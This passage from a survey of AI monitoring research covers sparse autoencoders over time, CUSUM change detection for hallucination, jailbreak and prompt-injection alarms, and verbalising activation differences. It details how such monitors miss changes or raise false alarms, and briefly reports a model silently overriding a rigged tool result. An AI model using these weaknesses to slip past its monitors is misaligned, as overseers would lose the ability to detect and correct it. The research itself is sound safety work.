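Suppose a persona adds the same vector u to every token of a turn. The average becomes x̄ + u, and the remainder is (x_t + u) − (x̄ + u) = x_t − x̄, the same as without the persona, however large u is. This is one reason Der and colleagues prefer a single autoencoder that learns both turn-level and token-level features over two separate autoencoders.

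### Learning how long each feature lasts

Tracking a slow signal takes time. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, make this explicit by giving each feature a memory. If a is a feature's activation at the current token, its stored strength h is

h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 0.999, learned separately for each feature during training. A feature with a high λ retains past information for longer. The values in the table come from applying the formula to a feature that starts at zero.

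| λ | Rise after one token of strength 1 | Tokens until a lasting activation reaches half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 693 |

A single odd word barely moves a feature with λ = 0.99, but a lasting change takes 69 tokens to reach half strength, and an old state takes just as long to fall by half after it ends. A monitor could combine fast and slow features, but choosing how much evidence to wait for is a problem in formal change detection.

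Luo and colleagues found that most features were fast and a small group were slow. The slowest features predicted a text's subject almost as well as features the researchers picked using subject labels. Learning the features and their timescales together worked better than adding a running average to an already trained autoencoder, so the memory accounted for only part of the benefit.

They also criticise Temporal Feature Analysis for deciding in advance which part of the code carries the context. At the same dictionary size, its attention module adds about a billion parameters, while their method adds about 16,000. They report that their method also reconstructs activations more accurately with an equivalent budget. This comparison concerns reconstruction, so it doesn't show which method is better at finding changes of state.

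### Features that stay steady across neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of an autoencoder's features for high-level content and train them to stay similar from one token to the next. (The ICLR version of *Priors in Time* also calls its method a Temporal SAE, but the two are different.) For the high-level code z_t of each token, one half of the added loss is

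−log [exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z^(j)_{t−1}))]

where s is cosine similarity and the sum includes the true previous token and previous tokens from other texts in the batch. The other half makes the same comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose there is only one other text. If the similarity is 0.9 with the true neighbour and 0.1 with the other token, the loss is about 0.37. If it is 0.9 with both, the loss rises to 0.69. Features therefore can't reduce the loss by staying constant everywhere. They have to be steady within a text and differ between texts.

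On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features were smoother than the matching group in an autoencoder trained without this loss (0.10 against 0.15, where lower is smoother), and reconstruction was about equally good. Bhalla and colleagues then joined four unrelated texts: a biology question, a letter from Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features changed clearly where one text ended and the next began.

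Some features stayed active after the text they corresponded to had ended. The encoder processes one activation at a time and has no memory, so the lingering signal must be in the model's activations. In a persistent autoencoder, the same pattern could come from the autoencoder's own memory, so a monitor that uses one could indicate that an old persona is still present after it has gone from the model's activations.

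### Larger units of text

Another way to remove word-level noise is to encode a longer passage at once. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) averages Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Its Mean-Chunk autoencoder reconstructs the average of the chunk it encodes, while its Cross-Chunk autoencoder predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the Cross-Chunk code has to capture something they share, such as their subject.

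Lubana and colleagues use prediction to identify what the context does not predict, while Cross-Chunk uses it to keep the information that carries over. This makes Cross-Chunk's code a natural candidate for tracking the slow signal. In a test of matching passages from the same document that shared few words, the correct passage was among Cross-Chunk's top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal Sparse Autoencoder.

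Mean-Chunk was better at finding general concepts than a standard autoencoder. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features had a stable meaning that surface patterns couldn't explain, compared with 17.2% of the autoencoder's.

Mean-Chunk also detected changes of plan without cue words such as "wait", which writers can use even when they aren't changing plan. Wang and colleagues removed these words from passages of backtracking but kept the change of plan. Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the changes, while the two token-level autoencoders each detected under 5%. On the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, the Temporal Sparse Autoencoder had the highest detection rate, so it apparently relied more on the cue words.

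Each of their chunks starts with no earlier context, unlike the turns of a live conversation, so a developer would need to check that the features still mean the same thing late in a conversation.

Der and colleagues use a whole turn as the unit, which suits a monitor that compares turns. They trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and had a language model judge how completely each list of features described a turn. The turn-averaged features won 79.7% of comparisons with token-level features ranked by their highest activation. But the token-level features identified the right turn among ten candidates with 95.0% accuracy, against 73.9% for the turn-averaged features. Averaging preserves a turn's overall character but loses the details that make it unique. It also hides when in the turn a change happened, and a monitor can't compute the full average until the turn ends.

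Measuring what is new can be more informative over units larger than a token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, encode only what a reasoning step adds to the steps before it. Their decoder can read the earlier steps, so the code doesn't need to repeat them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a classifier using these codes was up to 80.6% accurate at predicting whether a step was correct, compared with at most 74.4% for features from a token-level autoencoder and 70.5% for a naive baseline. On a harder set of problems, the token-level features did slightly better (86.9% against 86.2%).

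This doesn't contradict the finding that novel parts follow words, because a wrong step adds a wrong claim as well as new words. But the encoder is a small language model that reads the finished step. Its accuracy shows that the text contains signs of a mistake, but not that the model that wrote the step represented the mistake internally.

### Following a path without splitting it

A monitor can also read the state at selected points and join the readings into a path. *Meandering on Manifolds*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, does this for emotions in short stories. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B read each story and rate six emotions from 0 to 10 after every sentence. In separate runs without the rating questions, they recorded the activation at the end of each sentence. The activations followed paths along a curved surface on which similar emotions lay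 close together, and probes trained on these activations were very accurate.

Reading activations only at the ends of sentences avoids much of the word-by-word variation. Der and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the activation at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence. A path also shows the direction of a change, which its size alone doesn't. For example, a story that moves from joy to sadness and one that moves from joy to anger may cover similar distances in different directions. However, Goodfire tracked the emotions of the story, and a model can represent a villain's anger without adopting an angry persona. The researchers say more work is needed on how such representations change over time.

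### Limitations and tests on safety

Lubana and colleagues list three limitations of Temporal Feature Analysis. A single attention layer may capture some kinds of dependence on context better than others. The method still assumes that the novel parts of different tokens are independent. Changing the parts while the model is writing would be a stronger test of what they do. None of their main experiments includes a jailbreak, a change of persona or the start of deception.

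Bhalla and colleagues applied their autoencoder to safety by comparing the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset that Anthropic uses to train models to be helpful and harmless. The features revealed unsafe subjects and an accidental tendency for rejected answers to be longer. This comparison can help developers find flaws in training data, but it doesn't test whether the features detect a change within a conversation. The main experiments of Wang and colleagues don't test safety-relevant shifts either.

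Luo and colleagues ran the closest test, which looked for prompt injections in long contexts. Slow features kept an injection detectable long after it appeared, and changing those features altered a monitor's judgement. A lasting signal is useful when a monitor checks only occasionally. However, as with TaskTracker, detecting that the model has read an injection doesn't show that it has adopted the attacker's task.

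Der and colleagues examined one 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing, to complying, to producing repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back through a feature for jailbreak attempts to earlier features for AI safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons. Among token-level features, they found none specific to adversarial prompts, and tracing led back to unrelated ones such as "JSON". They chose the conversation and built the final diagram by hand, starting from a failure they already knew about, whereas a monitor would have to detect the change without knowing how the conversation ends.

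In a more direct experiment, researchers would insert a persona switch at a known turn and include harmless changes of subject as controls. They could then compare four scores on the same conversations: the size of the novel part, how far the predictable part moves, how far a running average of ordinary activations moves, and the output of a simple probe. If the predictable part detected the switch no better than the running average did, the extra network would be unnecessary for this task.

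## How soon can a monitor tell that a change has begun?

A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but reacts later. Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this trade-off. It assumes that a stream of readings follows one probability distribution up to an unknown position, the change point, and a different one afterwards. The readings could be a probe's scores at each token or turn.

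### From factory inspection to live alarms

Change detection grew out of quality control in factories. One of its earliest methods, the Shewhart chart, compares each measurement with a fixed limit, without using earlier ones. In 1954 E. S. Page introduced CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up evidence over many measurements. Page arrived at the rule by intuition, and in 1971 Gary Lorden proved that it detects a change almost as quickly as any rule can when false alarms are rare. Much of Lorden's early work on the subject came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024).

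A developer investigating an incident has the whole conversation and can use readings from long after the change to look for where it began. This is retrospective detection. A monitor that has to stop an answer midway needs live detection, which means deciding at every reading whether a change has begun, using only the readings so far.

A live alarm's average run length to false alarm, γ, is the average number of readings before it sounds when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the number of readings between a change and the alarm. Raising the alarm's threshold increases both. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a simulated series whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at reading 500, with noise ten times as large as the rise. The shift is invisible on a plot, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it after 60 readings. With a threshold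 of 1, CUSUM would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM first converts each reading x into a measure of evidence, the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

Here f₀ is the distribution of readings before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. The ratio is positive when a reading is more typical of the changed state. The rule keeps a running total W, which starts at zero and can't go below it:

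W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + ℓ(x(t)))

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. Without the reset at zero, a long normal stretch would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a later change would have to cancel it first.

Suppose a probe's scores have a mean of 0 before a change and 1 after it, with a variance of 1 throughout. If the noise is Gaussian, ℓ(x) is x − 0.5. In the invented series below, the change happens at reading 5.

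| Reading | Score | Evidence (score − 0.5) | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 1.9, CUSUM raises the alarm at reading 8, the fourth reading after the change. A rule that compares each score with 1.5 never raises it, because no single score is unusual enough.

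The running total also gives an estimate of when the change began. It last stood at zero at reading 4, so the change probably began at reading 5. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes this backtracking rule. The paper applies CUSUM to the model's uncertainty at each token of a prompt to find attack text appended to an ordinary request.

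CUSUM still depends on a choice of baseline. In this form, the baseline is the usual level, because CUSUM compares each score with 0.5, halfway between the usual level and the changed one. It also tracks how long the scores have stayed on the changed side of 0.5.

### The shortest possible delay

Let D be the average of ℓ(x) after the change. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it measures how much evidence a changed reading provides on average. Lorden's bound states that

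delay ≥ ln γ / D

The delay here is the average in the worst case, when the position of the change and the readings before it are as unfavourable as possible. Keeping false alarms to one in γ readings requires about ln γ units of evidence, and each reading after the change supplies about D units.

In the example, D is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 readings gives a bound of ln 1,000 / 0.5, or about 14 readings. The bound becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. At this setting, a standard approximation gives CUSUM an average delay of about 10 readings, so the formula is more useful for seeing how the delay changes than for predicting its length. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 5 readings to the bound. Halving the size of the shift cuts D to 0.125 and quadruples the bound to about 55 readings.

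The thresholds in the worked example were low enough to cause frequent false alarms, about one every 35 readings for the cumulative threshold of 1.9 and one every 15 for the per-reading threshold of 1.5. A fair comparison sets both rules to the same rate of false alarms. The table gives the average number of changed readings each rule needs to raise an alarm, including the one that triggers it.

| Average readings between false alarms | Per-reading threshold | CUSUM |
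|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 10 |

Accumulation therefore helps most when false alarms have to be rare. But the per-reading rule gives the best chance of catching a change at the first changed reading, as Xie and colleagues report. This matters if a model can do serious harm in one turn.

### Catching the start of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to detecting when a model begins to make things up. The test set had 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked false or unsupported passages, and 943 of the answers had at least one such passage. The detectors use 33 numbers per token, including text statistics, the output probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and a second model's judgement of whether the source supports the text. None of these are activations,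 so the method also works on models whose internals are closed.

Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for these features. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were far slower:

| Detector | Average delay for caught onsets (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, per token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear, per token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
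| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries a learned summary of earlier tokens forward, so it accumulates evidence even without CUSUM. But most of its advantage over the linear detector came from using a nonlinear score, which cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens even without memory. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear score cut the delay by another 4.5 tokens, and the network's use of wider context cut it by 1.9 more, which was within the margin of error. A developer with a mediocre probe should therefore improve the probe before working on the alarm rule.

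Each detector's average delay covers only the onsets it caught, and the detectors caught different ones. CUSUM on the recurrent network may look fast partly because it caught fewer of the difficult cases. When Itkin counted every miss as the longest possible delay, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Early false alarms probably explain some of the misses. Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a failure, and an answer has about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means slightly more than one per clean answer. This would also explain the otherwise odd result that the network with CUSUM caught more onsets, 32% instead of 24%, when Itkin allowed only one false alarm per 200 tokens.

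Even a successful alarm may come too late to prevent much of a made-up passage. These passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, which is close to the fastest detector's delay.

Itkin also looked for the cause of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens. The network's score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token in the features. Rescaling the score can't change this, because the threshold has to be rescaled with it. A feature comparing the answer with five resampled ones added new information, but the retrained network didn't use it. Itkin suggests that probes on a model's internal state might separate the two conditions better.

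### Alarms from activation probes

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measured how soon linear activation probes detect a failure with a clear onset, in which a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began in responses from three models, and the researchers checked the test set by hand. They trained the probes to respond starting 256 tokens before the onset, and set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses would raise an alarm. This false-alarm limit applies to a whole response, so it is much stricter than Itkin's, which applies per 100 tokens.

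| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC for whole responses | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Detected loops with an alarm before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Same figure for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm, relative to onset (tokens) | −172 | −137 | +108 |

The AUC is almost no help in judging how early a monitor detects a change. A rule that flags the last token of any response that hits the length limit also scored at least 0.998 on every model, although it can never give advance warning. When De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUC, the ranking agreed only weakly with the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each probe flagged.

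This study counts an alarm before the onset as a success, while Itkin's counts it as a failure. Both choices can be reasonable, because annotators place the onset where the text changes, and the activations may change earlier. On Apertus and Llama, the probes flagged more tokens as the loop approached, as they would if the internal state were already shifting. But loops in these models usually began after the point where a healthy response ends, so the probes may have been responding partly to length. On prompts from sources not used in training, the share of early alarms fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

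These probes compared each token with a threshold and accumulated nothing. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, ran CUSUM on activations across turns, to detect jailbreaks that build up gradually. Their monitor reads layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B just before each reply and converts the activation into a risk score r between 0 and 1. It then updates

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + ln[r/(1 − r)] − κ)

where κ is the average of the logarithmic term in harmless conversations. When G is close to the threshold, a small network simulates the next three turns under hostile and harmless messages. The monitor raises an early alarm if the two futures differ enough.

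On the main benchmark, the full system caught 88.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7.9% of harmless conversations. On average, the alarm came 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply. Without CUSUM, the system caught more attacks (93.8%) and gave earlier warning (1.49 turns), but false alarms rose to 13.8%. Accumulating evidence across turns made alarms less frequent and later, as theory predicts. Yan and colleagues didn't compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate, so a stricter threshold on single turns might have done as well as CUSUM.

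Their choice of the harmless average as κ could also cause false alarms in long conversations. CUSUM needs the evidence to be negative on average before a change, so that the total keeps returning to zero. With their κ, the evidence averages zero, and the total can rise by chance. In the example with means of 0 and 1, subtracting 0 instead of 0.5 would raise the false alarm rate from one per 1,000 readings to about one per 40 at the same threshold. The benchmark's conversations averaged about five turns, which leaves little time for this to happen.

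Simpler rules have done well in direct comparisons. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single calibrated threshold with sequential tests that learn how scores are distributed at each step. All the monitors used the same score from an external model that judged mathematical solutions or harmful conversations. The threshold raised its correct alarms earlier, but the sequential tests often caught more failures. Most of the labels applied to whole texts, so the study measured the fraction of the text processed before an alarm, rather than the delay after an onset. As in Itkin's study, the rules also caught different failures.

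The quality of the score mattered more than the rule here too. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors using a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those using the token probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions caught about half.

### Finding the change afterwards

Retrospective detection can evaluate every possible change point at once. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior probability that the change occurred at each position, then updates it according to how well a change there would explain the whole series.

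This calculation uses the eight scores and known means from the worked example and gives every position equal prior probability. The likelihood ratio for a change at reading 5 is e raised to the sum of the evidence from reading 5 onwards, or e^2.0 = 7.4. If a change happened, the probability that it began at reading 5 is this ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for all eight positions, or 27%. The probability is 18% for reading 6 and 16% for reading 3. If a change and no change were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of a change are now the average of the eight ratios, about 3.4 to 1.

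CUSUM's total of 2.0 is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so the two methods use the same evidence. The Bayesian version also shows how uncertain the change's position is. Four more scores of 1.0 would raise the odds to about 18 to 1, but a live alarm that must act at reading 8 can't use those later scores.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used a more flexible version to find single tokens that decide an answer. They had GPT-3.5 write a response, then had it write many alternative continuations from each token in that response. The final answers of these continuations show which outcomes were still likely at that point. At each token, they measured how far this distribution of outcomes had moved from the one at the start, so the resulting series of distances is a start-of-conversation score.

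The change-point model divides the series into segments, each with its own level and slope, and estimates how many changes occurred and where. Odds above 9 to 1 counted as support for at least one change. In one question about films, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, when the distribution suddenly concentrated on a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

Measuring only the distance from the start can hide later changes. If the most likely answer moves from A to B and then to C, B and C may be equally far from A, in which case the second change does not appear in the series. The method also needs many extra continuations at every token, so it suits research better than live monitoring. Because it tracks likely answers, researchers would need a separate test of whether activations shift at the same tokens.

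### Assumptions that conversations break

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that developers should monitor deployed models with sequential alarms, much as factories monitor production. Developers would check whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than judge one answer at a time. An alarm could lead to human review, or to suspending a feature until it is recalibrated. Xie mainly considers the stream of interactions with a deployed system, where model updates and new users can cause shifts. The argument also applies within one conversation, but Xie warns that each prompt depends on what came before, so the textbook assumptions fit poorly.

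**CUSUM needs a known, stable baseline.** In the running example, suppose the threshold is set for one false alarm per 1,000 readings when the normal level is 0. If a harmless conversation has a typical level of 0.6 instead, its evidence is positive on average, and a false alarm sounds after about 27 readings. If the typical level is −0.6, a switch that raises it by 1 brings it only to 0.4, and the average detection delay grows from 10 readings to about 60.

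A monitor's false alarm rate can vary widely between datasets. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) used activation probes to stop models from reasoning about questions that have no proper answer. On Qwen3-8B, the probe wrongly stopped reasoning on 4% of valid questions in one dataset and 44% in another.

A baseline taken from the opening turns may already contain the change. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), one check standardised its measurements against turns 1 to 30, but the early collapse in the models' behaviour began during those turns. CUSUM also performed poorly on changes that the researchers had scheduled at known points. With settings developed on GPT-4o-mini, it detected the drift within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

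CUSUM assumes that readings are independent. When neighbouring readings share the same errors, it counts those errors repeatedly as new evidence. If the correlation between adjacent readings is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is roughly three times what it would be with independent readings. Keeping false alarms equally rare then requires a threshold about three times as high, which makes the detection delay about three times as long.

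This correction applies to long delays and can badly overstate short ones. In Itkin's data, the network's scores at consecutive tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The correction predicted a delay of 126 tokens, but the detector took 11.5. It reacted within the span over which the scores were strongly correlated, so neither the formula that assumes independent scores nor the corrected one applied well.

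Dependence between readings also makes it hard to convert a false-alarm rate per reading into one per conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that a 5% rate per reading becomes 40% over ten independent readings, but could be anywhere from 5% to 50% if the readings are dependent. Developers can instead calibrate on whole conversations, by recording the highest score (or the highest CUSUM total) in each harmless conversation and setting the threshold from those maxima. Conversations are much closer to independent than the readings within them.

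Setting a threshold with a reliable false-alarm rate requires enough harmless conversations. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score seen in m of them, the probability that more than 5% of new harmless conversations will exceed it is at most 0.95^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. This assumes that future conversations resemble the ones used for calibration. In one test on agents exposed to prompt injections, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20%. Another monitor in that test had an AUC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

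The optimal rule also requires knowing what readings look like after the change. A CUSUM set to detect a rise in a score won't react if the score falls or becomes more erratic. Itkin's features changed mainly in their spread, and the shift in their averages accounted for only 0.4 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token.

Whether a monitor detects a change depends partly on the score it tracks. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested, on artificial token streams, a monitor that adds up how surprising each token is relative to the model's own uncertainty. The monitor raised alarms on 63% of healthy streams. It detected only 42% of repetition loops, because a model stuck in a loop is confident and its tokens aren't surprising.

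A detector can estimate the direction of a change from the data instead of assuming it, but chance movements in many directions then look like changes. When Itkin tried this on the network's 64-number internal state, the average delay was 18.1 tokens. A version with the direction fixed in advance had an average delay of 12.7 tokens and caught more onsets (31% against 22%). This favors giving a monitor a few specific directions to track, such as a persona axis, over having it look for any unusual movement.

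CUSUM also assumes that the change lasts. With both rules set to one false alarm per 1,000 readings in the running example, the per-reading threshold is about 3.1 and the cumulative threshold is about 5.1. A single score of 4, followed by a return to normal, exceeds the per-reading threshold but adds only 3.5 to the cumulative total. A developer who expects both brief and lasting changes can run the two rules together, raising both thresholds somewhat to keep the combined false-alarm rate the same.

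## Can a change in activations be described in words?

A probe detects change only along the direction its developers chose in advance. A monitor on the Assistant Axis can detect a model leaving its default persona, but it may miss a model that starts to treat an English-speaking user as Russian. A sparse autoencoder covers many more directions, but its dictionary is also fixed, and someone has to work out what each feature means. A written description isn't limited to a fixed list, so it could describe a change that nobody had thought to look for.

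Two recent methods use one language model to describe another's activations. Researchers have applied both to differences between activations, though mostly to differences between two models.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes pairs of language models trained to translate activations into text and back. The verbaliser writes a description of one activation, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study.

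If h is the activation and ĥ is the rebuilt version, the verbaliser's basic reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Both vectors have length 1, so the reward depends only on the angle between them. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.2, and a perfect match gives 0.

This reward does not require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalisers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore started by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty for moving far from the verbaliser's starting behaviour.

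They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

The missing variance matters if a monitor describes two turns separately and compares the descriptions. Let V be the variance of the activations. With an FVE of 0.7, each reconstruction has an average squared error of 0.3V. If the errors are independent, the difference between two reconstructions has an average squared error of 0.6V. The squared difference between two activations with correlation r averages 2V(1 − r), which is below 0.6V when r is above 0.7. For two similar turns, the error could therefore be larger than the actual difference. Descriptions of similar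 activations probably omit some of the same information, which would reduce the problem.

The descriptions also make false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that was not mentioned in the passage. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. If an invented detail appears at turn 5 but not at turn 6, a simple comparison of the descriptions would show a change that may not exist in the activations. A developer should therefore generate several descriptions of each turn to measure how much they vary when the activations are the same.

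### Following descriptions through a transcript

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language at each point in five such transcripts. Mentions of the language the model would switch to appeared well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

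Counting certain words in the descriptions gives a number that a monitor can track like a probe's score. But the researchers knew which words to count only after reading the descriptions, and they doubt they could have thought of the right question in advance.

Where a description appears in the text can also help explain a behaviour. In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception at the answer but not at the tokens before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

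This method uses about 500 tokens per description, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor could choose a few positions with a change score that takes little compute, then describe only those.

### Asking questions about a difference

An activation oracle answers questions about activations, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts and predict the words before or after an activation. They also designed the oracles to accept differences between activations, although the training data contained none.

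The oracle receives an outside vector v through a placeholder token in its own prompt. If h is the oracle's activation at that token, the new activation is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖ discards the length of v. A difference of (0.03, 0.04) and one of (3, 4) both add (0.6, 0.8) times ‖h‖, so the oracle receives the same input for a tiny change as for a large one in the same direction. Natural language autoencoders also rescale their input.

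When nothing important has changed between two turns, the difference between their activations mostly reflects wording. Rescaling makes this difference as large as an important one, so the oracle will probably describe it as something meaningful. The small changes from turn to turn during a slow fade have the same problem. A monitor should therefore measure the size of a difference before asking the oracle to describe it.

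The question can also influence the answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks its user is Russian could give a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence, because the verbaliser has no such hint.

### Arithmetic with activations

A difference between activations can be described only if adding and subtracting activations changes the description in a sensible way. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with word analogies on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used existing autoencoders trained only on single activations.

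For the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", the calculation is

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

The researchers ran each word in a separate prompt, added and subtracted the activations, and had the autoencoder describe the result. Across 30,176 combinations, using activations at the word's own position, the descriptions included the target word ("queen" in this example) in 80–87% of cases and almost never included the subtracted word. Of the two added words, the one in the role of "king" appeared in 27–34% of cases and the one in the role of "woman" in 45–78%.

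The target might have come up simply because "woman" suggests "queen", so the researchers looked separately at analogies where the third word's activation alone never produced the target. The combined activation still produced it in 77–82% of those cases.

These results suggest that a description of "after minus before" would include what is new and omit what has gone. To identify which persona or task has disappeared, a monitor could also describe "before minus after".

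But an analogy is an easier input than a plain difference. Write each activation as c + m, where c is common to all the model's activations and m is specific to one of them. The two calculations give

analogy: c + m(king) − m(man) + m(woman)

difference: m(after) − m(before)

The part that activations share remains in the analogy but cancels in the difference, so the difference is unlike anything in the autoencoder's training data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues give this as a reason to train the autoencoder further on differences. A simpler fix to test would be adding the model's average activation to the difference before describing the result.

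The rate also depends on the choice of token. At the first formatting token after the word, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 54%. At the token that names the next speaker, none of the models' descriptions mentioned any of the four words.

### Comparing two models

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then compared finetuned models, which have had extra training, with their originals. For each of the four models, they used 20 finetuned versions that hint at a secret word without saying it. They ran each finetuned version and its original on the same neutral prompts, subtracted the original's activation from the finetuned version's, and described the difference.

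The descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the finetuned models. They also mentioned "book" and "song" for models with other secrets, so success on those two words is weak evidence that the method works. A monitor would need a similar control, because some words may appear in its descriptions regardless of what has changed.

The secret word was easiest to recover at tokens before the user's prompt. Inside the prompt, success rates were mostly below 30%, even though only one of four descriptions had to be correct. The early tokens are convenient for comparing models because they can be used with any prompt. But they can't show changes within a conversation, because the activations in the system prompt stay exactly the same as the conversation grows. Comparing turns requires later tokens, where this method was weaker.

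The autoencoder was also weaker on broad traits, which resemble a change of persona more than a secret word does. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had been trained to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An investigating model tried to identify what had changed, and a grader scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67 with autoencoder descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several tools for reading differences. An investigator that could only chat with the models scored 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, and the investigator mistook these labels for the main finding.

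Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, helped the verbaliser. The training used six secret words and a set of analogies, and the test used seven new secrets. With one description taken at every position, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Training data for changes within a conversation should be easier to produce, because a developer can insert a switch and label it without finetuning a new model.

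### Same weights, different context

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how the choice of training method affects whether interpretability tools can find a hidden habit, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. It also includes habits produced by an instruction, with no change to the weights, which is a closer parallel to a conversation.

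They ran the same model on 20 unrelated prompts with and without the instruction. At each matching token of the prompt, they subtracted the activation without the instruction from the one with it. They left out the instruction's tokens and gave the differences to an activation oracle. Another language model then guessed the habit from the oracle's descriptions.

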